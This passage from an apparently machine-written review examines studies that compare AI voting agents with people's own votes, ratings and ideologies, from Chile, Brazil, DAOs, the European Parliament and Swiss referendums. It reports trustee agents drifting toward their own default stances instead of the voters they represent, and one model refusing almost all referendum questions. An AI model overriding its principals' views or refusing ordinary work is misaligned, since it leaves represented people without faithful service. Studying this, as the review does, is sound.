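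The Convention's rules encouraged strategic voting. According to *It's the procedures, stupid* (Ginsburg and Álvarez, 2023), an article needed the votes of two thirds of the serving members. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against, although Chumacero treats abstentions as missing data. If the full Convention rejected a committee's report, the committee could revise it, but a second rejection was final. A member who liked a report's aims might vote against it the first time in the hope of a bolder version, then vote for a revision they disliked to prevent a final rejection.

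Members could also vote the same way for opposite reasons. Navia and Roldán (2025), in *Roll Call Votes in the Constitutional Writing Processes in Chile, 2021–2023*, found that when blocs in the Convention and its successor agreed, they were mostly opposing something. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020), in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that standard methods of estimating ideology assume the two extremes never vote together against moderates. If a communist rejects a mild reform as too weak and a conservative rejects it as too strong, those methods may misplace both. Profiles that applied the two ideologies correctly would then appear less accurate than they are.

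Members' votes are thus a noisy standard for judging whether a model has applied a definition well. They can make a profile look worse than it is, while the rule for informative proposals can make it look better. The correlations don't show how large either effect is.

### Profiles that ignore content

To judge how strong the models' correlations are, Chumacero built two profiles from the voting records of the most left-wing and most right-wing members, without using any proposal text. Agreement with the left-wing member's record correlated with the other members' positions at −0.968, and agreement with the right-wing member's record at 0.962. Both correlations are stronger than any model achieved with a profile of the same side.

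They are high because most votes follow a single left–right division. If the members stood in a line from left to right, each proposal would split the line at one point, and two members would disagree only on proposals that split it somewhere between them. Agreement with the member at the right-hand end would therefore fall steadily toward the left, whatever the proposals were about. Any profile that votes consistently like someone at one end will put the members in nearly the right order.

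Such a profile can also be wrong about many proposals. Suppose that a faultless Right profile has an affinity of a with some member, and that someone reverses a random share e of its votes. The expected affinity becomes

e + (1 − 2e)a.

If e is 20%, a member's affinity falls from 90% to 74%, or rises from 10% to 26%. The members stay in the same order, apart from random noise that mostly affects those who were close together. A model that misjudged one proposal in five could therefore have almost the same correlation as one that misjudged none.

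Chumacero acknowledges that a high correlation is weak evidence and treats it only as a check that a profile points in the right direction. Ginsburg and Álvarez describe the Convention's proposals as often very left-leaning, so right-wing members may have voted "no" more often than others. If so, a profile that rejects every proposal would also put members in roughly the right order without applying any values, which makes it a useful further control.

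### The missing comparison of single proposals

Testing whether a model scores proposals as a person would requires comparing their votes on each proposal. Chumacero's appendix contains the prompts, the definitions and several checks on the correlations, but it doesn't compare the human expert's votes with the models' in this way. The study also gives no measure of agreement between human coders. It therefore can't show how often a model and a person reached the same verdict, or how often two people would have.

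The published counts show that the scorers disagreed about many proposals. Copilot found 2,103 informative proposals and Grok found 1,195, so Copilot predicted a split on at least 908 where Grok did not. Even so, the correlations for their Right profiles differ by only 0.05. The human expert expected the left and the right to differ on 1,452 proposals, 257 more than Grok's total. The models also disagreed about what the proposals concerned, with Claude classing 168 as mainly economic and Gemini 587.

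For each of the 1,452 proposals on the expert's list, an evaluator could compare the vote the expert assigned to the right with the vote each model assigned. The evaluator could also count the proposals on which a model gave no verdict or had both sides vote the same way. The expert probably rejected most of these proposals on the right's behalf, so the evaluator should report agreement separately for approvals and rejections. To provide a human baseline, a second expert would need to code at least a sample using the same written definitions as the models.

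Chumacero computed confidence intervals by resampling the Convention's members, to see whether one model's correlation was reliably higher than another's. On the Right profile, only Copilot's correlation was clearly lower than the others'. The intervals don't show how much the results would change with different proposals or a second run of the prompts.

### Eight definitions that behave like two

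The models seem to have used little of the detail in the definitions. On informative proposals, Copilot's five left-leaning profiles all have a correlation of −0.911, and its three right-leaning profiles all have 0.820. Claude, Gemini and Grok each have the same correlation, to three decimal places, for their conservative, libertarian and right-wing profiles. When Chumacero tightened the rule to require three profiles on each side, the set of informative proposals did not change for Claude, Copilot and Grok, because every informative split they predicted already had at least three on each side.

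Conservatives and libertarians should disagree more than this. The conservative definition mentions traditional values and possible limits on reproductive rights, while the libertarian one emphasises individual liberty. Chumacero's task design may be partly responsible. One version of the prompt asked for all eight ideologies in a single table, which may have encouraged a model to repeat its answers across a row. The definition of a social democrat also ends with a sentence that closely repeats the socialist's economic views. Whatever the cause, the study shows value sensitivity mainly between the left and the right.

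### Separating real political blocs

Chumacero regards a second test as the strongest evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on estimated positions. The test is whether members of a political bloc have a higher affinity with the ideology that suits the bloc than other convention members do. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the bloc has a higher affinity with that ideology than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation between the two groups, and 1 means perfect separation.

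| Bloc and profile | Members | Human expert | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDI, a right-wing party (Conservative profile) | 21 | 0.992 | 0.991 to 0.997 |
| Chile Digno, mainly the Communist Party (Communist profile) | 11 | 0.714 | 0.759 to 0.801 |

The expert had no conservative or communist profile, so the human figures use the Right profile and its reverse.

Separating the right from everyone else is enough to produce most of the nearly perfect result for UDI. The right-wing coalition won 37 seats. Ranking those 37 members first, in random order, would already give an AUC of about 0.94 for UDI's 21 members.

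By a similar calculation, the Communist profile looks weak. Fábrega classes two of the main electoral lists as left-wing, including the one the Communist Party belonged to, and together they won 55 seats. Ranking their members first, in random order, would give an AUC of about 0.85 for Chile Digno, higher than any model's. The bloc is so small that the difference could be due to chance, since ChatGPT's interval runs from 0.57 to 0.90. Communists may also not have been the most left-wing voters in the Convention. Campos-Parra and Navia (2025), in *Ideological polarization in roll call votes in constitutional conventions*, found that independents took more extreme positions than party members.

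Chumacero suggests that the models separated Chile Digno better than the expert did because a definition of communism is more informative than "not right-wing". The intervals overlap too much to establish this, and the scorers used different proposals. A better test would compare each model's Communist profile with its Left profile on the same proposals. The two profiles have identical correlations with members' positions in four of the five models, so they would probably perform about equally well.

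### Older ratings by interest groups

Interest groups have calculated something like affinity for decades. *More Than a Score* (Charnock, 2018) traces the practice to two American groups founded in the mid-twentieth century, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA). *Dimensions of Interest Group Evaluation of the U.S. Senate, 1969-1978* (Poole, 1981) describes how a group picks ten to thirty votes, announces the correct way to vote on each, and calculates the percentage that each legislator got right. Some groups also counted absences as wrong votes.

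A group that rates legislators chooses both the votes and the right answers, and may choose them to make its friends look good. Chumacero's method applies a published definition to every proposal that is clear enough, so an outsider can check a model's answers against the text. But affinity shares some problems with the older ratings.

*The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) compared the ADA's ratings with those of a conservative group, the American Conservative Union (ACU). From 1971 to 1996, the two groups' ratings of House members correlated at −0.92, although the groups picked almost entirely different votes. They still disagreed widely about individual members. When the ACU gave a House member 0, the ADA gave the same member 100 only 18.5% of the time. Each group distinguished more finely among its friends than among its opponents.

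The choice of votes also affects the scale. Brunell and colleagues cite earlier work by James Snyder, who argues that legislators look more extreme than they are when groups leave out lopsided votes. Chumacero's rule may have a similar effect. In the invented example, the two members were five points apart on all the proposals and 56 points apart on the informative ones. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (2014), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, warn that scales can shift and stretch when the set of votes changes. Each of Chumacero's models has its own set of informative proposals, so an affinity of 70% with Copilot's Right profile may not mean the same as 70% with Grok's.

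The older ratings also show when left–right positions are a poor basis for comparison. Poole found that a single left–right line accounted for about 80% of the variance in interest groups' ratings of US senators. It accounted for over 90% of the variance in the ratings of the ADA and the ACA, but only 27% in those of the National Taxpayers Union, which mostly rated votes on spending. Liberals wanted to spend on welfare and conservatives on defence, so the union gave them similar ratings. An agent that applied the union's values perfectly would do badly on Chumacero's first test, because its scores would depend little on left–right position. A council whose priorities cut across party lines therefore needs a reference made by people scoring the proposals under its own value set, instead of legislators' left–right positions.

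## Experiments that compare agents with people's own votes and ratings

The Chilean study gave its models written ideologies. Other researchers have tested agents that receive no value set and must predict what a particular person would say from that person's background, survey answers or conversation. They compare the agent's answer with the person's own vote or rating. An error can come from inferring the wrong values or from misapplying the right ones.

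### Individuals and groups in Brazil

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies, about 33 per person. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used these choices to test Hidalgo's idea of voting agents. They trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the choices of the other half. The input for each prediction was the two policies and a short description of the volunteer, including age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

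The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose between Lula's policies and others, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

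A harder rule to beat would be to pick the more popular policy in every pair. If three quarters of people prefer one policy to the other in a typical pair, this rule is right 75% of the time without any information about the person. An accuracy of 77% could therefore come mostly from predicting which policies are popular among Brazilians in general.

To measure the group's preferences, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each policy's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it won:

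Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose policy i over policy j. They then asked how well a small sample of volunteers could reproduce the win rates of all 267. A 5% sample, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variance in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

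The small sample does badly because each policy appears in only about 13 of its comparisons, which gives its win rate a standard error of around 14 points. A model's predictions cover many more comparisons, and their errors cancel unless they favour the same policies. The correlation also barely falls when a model exaggerates the gap between two policies. If 75% of people prefer one policy to another and a model predicts that everyone does, it has the order right but misjudges a quarter of the people and misses all the opposition. A council could use such a model to find out which policies are popular, but not how many residents will object.

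Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree, so a forecast for a mostly conservative town might be worse than these results suggest. The group's preferences had an estimated test–retest reliability of 95%, which probably makes them much steadier than any single answer. Without the same figure for individuals, it's hard to know how many of the models' apparent mistakes came from people changing their minds.

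### Ballots with many projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Their ballots are harder to predict than a choice between two policies because they list many projects and can ask for approvals, points or ranks. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 the instructions that 180 students had received in an experiment with 24 projects in Zurich. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 typically approved 5 and LLaMA-2 usually approved about 7. If a voter approves many projects, an agent like this could identify that voter's favourites and still leave out most of the projects the voter would approve.

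The researchers also had the models vote as particular students, using personas based on each student's survey answers about districts, types of project and the importance of cost. They compared individual ballots by Jaccard similarity and the group's ranking of projects by Kendall's tau. Jaccard similarity is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on either.

| Voter | Similarity to the student's ballot | Similarity to the group's ranking |
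|---|---|---|
| Random choice of five projects | 0.13 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The first row shows the results expected by chance. A similarity of 0.30 means that GPT-4 and the student shared, on average, a little over two of their five projects, compared with one by chance. GPT-4 followed the personas more strictly than the students followed their own stated preferences. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and a similar share to their favourite type of project, and GPT-4 gave a larger share to both. If the task had been to apply the stated preferences, some of the votes where GPT-4 differed from the student might have counted as correct.

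Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used real ballots from Aarau in Switzerland and data from US presidential elections. They measured how often a language model's ballot agreed with a person's on pairs of options. The models matched individuals 84.5% of the time in the American elections, 28% in a survey held before the Aarau vote, and under 6% in the vote itself. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal details did slightly better than the language models.

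The winning projects matched far better than the ballots did. Under two voting rules meant to represent voters proportionally, the average match was 69.9%. One of these rules, equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters were missing. A close match under this rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent filled in the ballots correctly.

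Both studies found that people were more consistent than models across ballot formats. In Zurich, the average tau between the group's rankings under different formats was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.81 means about 90% of pairs keep their order. In Aarau, individual choices were 97.1% consistent for people and between 71% and 76% for the four models with published figures. Llama 3 was the most consistent of these four, apparently because it kept choosing from a limited set of projects. Any agent that always picks the same few projects would look consistent. These models are several generations old, and current ones may do better.

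### How much the agent knows about the person

A short persona leaves out most of what shapes someone's opinions. Park and colleagues tested how much agents improve when given more information about a person. An automated voice interviewer spoke with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, and the agents then predicted their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes.

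| What the agent knew | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The person's short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The agents with demographic details did barely better than the 59.3% that comes from always giving the sample's most common answer.

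Another check is whether an agent agrees more often with the person it represents than with a generic agent given no information about anyone. On a subset of 200 participants, the demographic agents agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. The agents with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so the extra information made them more specific to the person.

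Agents given interviews and surveys also predicted personality traits better than agents given demographic details. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's own scores, compared with 0.73. They did no better in five economic games played for real money, where they missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the agents with demographic details. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

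Researchers often call an agent built to copy one person a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that misses by one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

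| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers reach. Almost all of that improvement came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond, and the 500 answers added almost nothing to the demographic details. The correlations show a clearer benefit, but 0.20 is still low.

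To measure this, the correlation has to be calculated across people. When it is calculated across questions, a twin can do well just by giving the popular answer to each one, much as an agent can match a panel without using its value set. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study calculated its correlation across questions, which is one reason the correlation looked so much higher. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, likewise found that models often achieved low average error by staying close to the population's typical answers.

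The results from interviews are more encouraging, possibly because the model was newer (Claude Opus 5.5) and the questions resembled what people had already discussed. Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar questions. An agent that votes on policy will face both familiar and unfamiliar proposals, and its owner may not know which kind will come next.

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, an essay whose co-authors include Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a small test with real proposals in a class at Stanford's business school. Thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals before they knew the votes would be used as a test. The students then trained agents by discussing their own principles with them. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, and two matched all ten. The students who trained those two had both pushed them towards difficult questions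 or arguments.

The essay puts the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were guessing at random. But the average agent did better than chance. If each of thirty agents had a 62% chance of matching each vote, about one class in forty would have two or more perfect scores. The result is still weak evidence that some agents were better than others, but two students are too few to show that their training method was the reason.

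### Stated views and long-term interests

All of these studies count an agent as wrong if it departs from what the person said, but an agent meant to look after someone's interests might do so on purpose. Fulay and colleagues used their hundred imaginary Americans to compare models acting as delegates and as trustees. A delegate predicted how each person would vote, while a trustee estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no and voted for whichever was better.

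In one version, the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The total for an option was

U = Σ αᵗuₜ, for t = 0 to 5,

where uₜ is the score for period t and α sets how much the future counts. Suppose a model thinks that a congestion charge will hurt a driver at first and help later, and scores a yes at 30, 40, 60, 70, 75 and 80 and a no at 50 throughout. If α is 1, the totals are 355 and 300, and the trustee votes yes. If α is 0.5, they are about 81 and 98, and it votes no. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the choice of α decides the vote.

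Fulay and colleagues tested both roles on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, and on contested ones, such as immigration and the minimum wage. They also asked each model for its default stance, meaning its vote when it had no voter to represent. On the subjects where experts agree, trustees that emphasised the long term usually moved towards the experts' position. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the imaginary voters to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and its answers on some subjects changed with the wording. Its votes on tariffs matched the experts 64% of the time as a delegate and 3% as a trustee.

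On contested subjects, the trustees moved towards the models' own defaults.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the default | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

These defaults were mostly liberal. On average across the models, votes cast on behalf of imaginary Republicans matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee one. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. The gap between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustees' votes depended much less on whom they represented.

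The better match with experts is hard to interpret, because every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five subjects. A trustee would have moved toward the experts whether it reasoned well about people's welfare or fell back on its default. Testing subjects on which a model's default contradicts the experts would distinguish the two explanations.

Delegates and trustees need different reference scores. If a resident opposes the congestion charge but would benefit from it over thirty years, a delegate should vote "no" and a trustee "yes". Researchers can check the delegate against the resident's own vote, but a trustee needs another standard, such as the resident's opinion after hearing the evidence, or their opinion of the policy years later. Expert consensus is an option only where it exists, and it concerns what a policy does more than how much a particular person should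 care. Fulay and colleagues used fictional voters, so nobody could check the delegates' votes against real ones either.

### People's opinions of their own agents

Several studies in 2026 asked people whether their agent represented them well, which is easier than measuring agreement. In the largest, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped to divide budgets among priorities for AI policy. On deepfakes, for example, the priorities were better detection, public education, penalties and the right to have content removed. Each participant tried three procedures on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four agents playing other people. In another, an agent that had interviewed them spoke in their place. In the third, they gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone.

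Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single model. The paper's main result, from a questionnaire after each procedure, is that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and speaking in person. Based on the published effect sizes, agents closed 58% of the gap in the direct comparison at the end and 40% in ratings during the procedures.

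Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't say. But these judgements explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between sending an agent and speaking in person. Participants whose agents argued more assertively were more satisfied with being represented, compared with speaking for themselves. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". Satisfaction evidently depends on things other than accuracy, such as having a say and seeing someone argue forcefully for one's view.

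Anthis and colleagues measured agreement between budgets only in separate experiments with simulated people. In one set of 6,000 discussions, the final budget overlapped by an average of 75.0% with a simulated person's preferred budget, and by 68.8% with the budgets preferred by simulated people in other groups on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore added about 6 points, and most of the 75% reflected what the simulated people wanted on average.

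*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the public use of Habermolt, the platform where personal agents deliberate for their owners. By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. An agent can join a discussion on its own, using what it remembers about its owner, or interview the owner about the topic first. Owners can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform's own system, only 8 had revised one.

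The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The similarity of the opinions gives some reason for concern. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, with 1 meaning essentially the same content. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those based on a fresh interview averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words. Agents with longer profiles of their owners didn't write more distinctive opinions.

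Similarity is only indirect evidence of inaccuracy, since the owners may really have agreed. Also, only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews. The platform's researchers tested whether its consensus statements represented the participants, but they had language models judge this from the agents' profiles. When a single model wrote a specific statement, that statement beat a baseline in 26% of one judge's clear verdicts and 87% of another's. Verdicts that differ this much can't settle the question, so researchers have to ask the participants.

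### Approval and measured agreement in the same people

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, asked people for their opinions of their agents and separately tested how well the agents agreed with them. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Each completed a survey, read a description of themselves that a model had written from their responses, and corrected it in an interview. They then answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed substantially, a model updated the description and they tried again.

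Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. Fell then gave the people and their agents new scenarios, without showing the people how their agents had answered. Agreement between people and their agents ranged from complete, for some participants, to almost none. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did, and the agents expressed strong views more often. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour and the person against in every clear disagreement. The agents wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid, while the people worried about needing the car in an emergency.

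| Study | What the represented people thought or did | What a separate comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 10 of 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well | Agreement on new questions ranged from almost none to complete |
| Anthis and colleagues | Most agreed that their agent was accurate | Simulated people's budgets overlapped with the result by 75%, and by 69% without their agent |
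| Low and colleagues | 83 of 91 never revised an opinion | Opinions written without a fresh interview were more alike |

Only Fell's comparison involves the same people on both sides, but it is very small. It also did not retest its participants, so it can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves on such unfamiliar questions. Their inconsistency probably explains some of the disagreement, but it would not explain why the disagreements about car charging all went in the same direction.

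Fell suggests several reasons why people overrated their agents. The participants had mostly seen successes, because they had corrected the failures until the agent got those questions right. An agent can pass that kind of test by learning the answers to three questions. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as personal (the Barnum effect) and to value things they helped to make. Each person also saw only one agent, so someone who read a sensible answer about choice and transparency couldn't know that everyone else's agent gave much the same answer.

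People may also move towards their agent. Some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Anthis and colleagues found that participants' own budgets shifted by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent spoke for them, and by 15.4 when they spoke themselves. If a person reconsiders and prefers the agent's answer, it seems harsh to call that answer an error. Fell accepts this, and argues that on unfamiliar topics there may be no fixed opinion for the agent to match. But agreement reached this way isn't evidence that the agent would have predicted the person's original view. To test that, an evaluator has to record the person's scores before showing them the agent's.

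As a further check, researchers could have people rate both their own agent and a stranger's, without telling them which is which. Anthis and colleagues did something similar with simulated people and written policies. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own group had written, but also in 69% of the policies other groups had written. If real people approved of agents at those rates, they would approve of their own agent only 1.3 times as often as a stranger's. They would disapprove of a stranger's agent about three times as often as their own (31% versus 10%), so disapproval would be stronger evidence than approval of whose agent they had rated.

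## Comparisons with recorded votes and public comments

Recruiting people to score proposals is slow and expensive, but people have already voted on many thousands of real ones in parliaments, referendums and online organisations. An evaluator can give an agent the same proposals and count how often its votes match theirs. The count is hard to interpret because a recorded vote doesn't show which values the voter applied, and the agent may have had access to the result.

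### An agent in eight blockchain-based organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online body whose members vote on proposals, usually with voting power proportional to the tokens they hold. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs that run financial services. For each proposal, the agent gathered the text, the forum discussion, market data, the votes cast so far and the results of similar proposals. The researchers instructed it to choose the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, so its value set was explicit but very short.

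The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average voter. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents and blockchains, this is the most systematic evaluation to date and suggests that language models can already approximate the median voter.

The agent's percentage counts each proposal once, while the human percentage averages across voters who took part at least five times, so a proposal with thousands of voters counts far more there than one with ten. Capponi and colleagues also break agreement down by type of proposal.

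| Type of proposal | Proposals | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, asks for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, asks for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

These rows average 92.5% for the agent and 88.1% for people when weighted by the number of proposals, so the agent's lead shrinks from 16 points to about 4. When the researchers weight votes by tokens, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for people. But the 0.908 may not be a figure for people, because one of the paper's tables reports 0.908 as the average share of individual voters who agreed with the agent.

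The prevalence problem also makes high agreement easy to reach in these organisations. On three quarters of the proposals, the winning option received at least 98% of the voting power. An agent that approved everything might have done nearly as well as this one, but the paper doesn't report that baseline. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites acceptance rates of about 75% to 90% on three early DAO platforms.

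The 156 proposals on which the winner had no more than 60% of the voting power are a harder test. The agent matched 54.2% of these outcomes (95% confidence interval about 46% to 62%). Capponi and colleagues conclude that it keeps its advantage over typical voters, but they give no human figure for this set, and people must also match fewer outcomes when votes are close. The agent sided with 67% of individual voters but only 45% of the voting power, so it may have agreed more with small holders than with large ones. Some of the recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Winners held only 37% of the voting power on average, yet three quarters of these votes had two options, and the winner of a two-option vote should have at least half unless many members abstain.

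The agent could see the votes cast so far, but copying the leading option explains little of its agreement with the outcomes. When it had to choose before voting began, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes, and it changed its choice on only 4% of proposals.

The match doesn't show that the agent applied the instruction about growth, either. The voters had no such instruction, and the researchers didn't rerun the agent with a different goal. They found that token prices rose about as often after decisions the agent supported as after the members' actual decisions, but this was almost bound to happen because the two coincided 92.5% of the time. When they differed, the organisation never carried out the agent's choice, so prices couldn't show whether it was better.

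DAO votes also tend to match the vote of the proposal's author. Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a voting platform that by default shows the author's vote and the running total. An option that the author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option that the author didn't choose. Approving options had an advantage of 27.1 points and first-listed options 7.7. Only about a third of the advantage for the author's choice came from the author's own tokens. Other members may have deferred to the author, or the author may have picked an option that was popular anyway. Researchers therefore can't tell from a tally alone whether members trusted the author or judged the proposal itself.

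*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes a voting method whose records would also show why a proposal was rejected. Members, and later agents, would rate each option against weighted criteria, much as in the council example.

### Simulated members of the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2026) had language models vote as 710 real members of the parliament on 47 important proposals from 2024. Each persona included the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. The models' information about each proposal came from speeches by the groups' representatives, with names and parties removed.

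The researchers scored the predictions with F1, also called specific agreement, which measures how well the model and the members match on one kind of vote. Weighted F1 averages F1 over "for", "against" and "abstain", weighting each by how often members cast it. Because 77% of the votes were "for", always predicting "for" gives a weighted F1 of 0.666. The best model, the larger of two Llama 3 versions, reached 0.793.

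| Political group | Model | Always "for" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 | 0.190 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.099 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.015 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.309 |
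| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | 0.394 |

In the first column, the model scores highest for the Socialists and the liberals, but always predicting "for" works about as well for both. The model improves on that baseline most for the two groups on the right, where its scores are lowest. Even that improvement may only reflect prior information that these groups often vote against proposals. A stronger baseline classified each group's representative as speaking for or against a proposal, then predicted that vote for the whole group. It scored 0.762 overall, and for the European People's Party it beat the personas by 0.823 to 0.804.

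In a test with the smaller Llama model, Kreutner and colleagues found that adding the national party to a persona with only the member's name raised the weighted F1 from 0.681 to 0.722. Adding the rest of the persona raised it only to 0.728. A model can therefore predict many of these votes from how a party usually behaves, without weighing the proposal against any values.

The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained on 6% of votes. The researchers note that opposition groups are free to abstain for strategic reasons, and that members may abstain when their national party and European group disagree. An agent that scores proposals by a set of values isn't meant to reproduce either kind of abstention, so this comparison would mark it down even when it did its task correctly.

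The researchers also rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite side using the same information. Personas from the far left and the right changed their votes much more often than those from the centre. The policies were the same, so an agent that learns about proposals from debates may respond to the balance of the speeches as well as to the policy.

### Forty-eight Swiss referendums

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the booklets for 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The main test provided only each booklet's summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost all the questions, which left eight models. These were not assigned a value set or persona, so their votes reflect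 default positions.

The same models also answered Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that most members of the Swiss parliament had completed. The models' answers tended to agree most with left-wing parties, while their referendum votes, which Barmettler compared with the parties' official recommendations, tended to agree most with the centre. On average, the models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums.

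A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it sided more with the left or the right on the referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). With only eight models, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.55, so a real link cannot be ruled out. The models' questionnaire answers were also very similar, which left little variation to predict from. The shift in which parties they agreed with is stronger evidence, because all eight models tilted less towards the left on the referendums than on the questionnaire.

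Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but hesitate to support a specific bill that has costs. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less often, even if it hasn't become conservative. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

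A council that wants to know how an agent will score bills therefore has to test it on real bills, because abstract questions about values are a poor substitute. An agent might say that cutting emissions matters most and agree that polluters should pay, then reject every congestion charge. Smartvote's questions were already fairly concrete, and one asked about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

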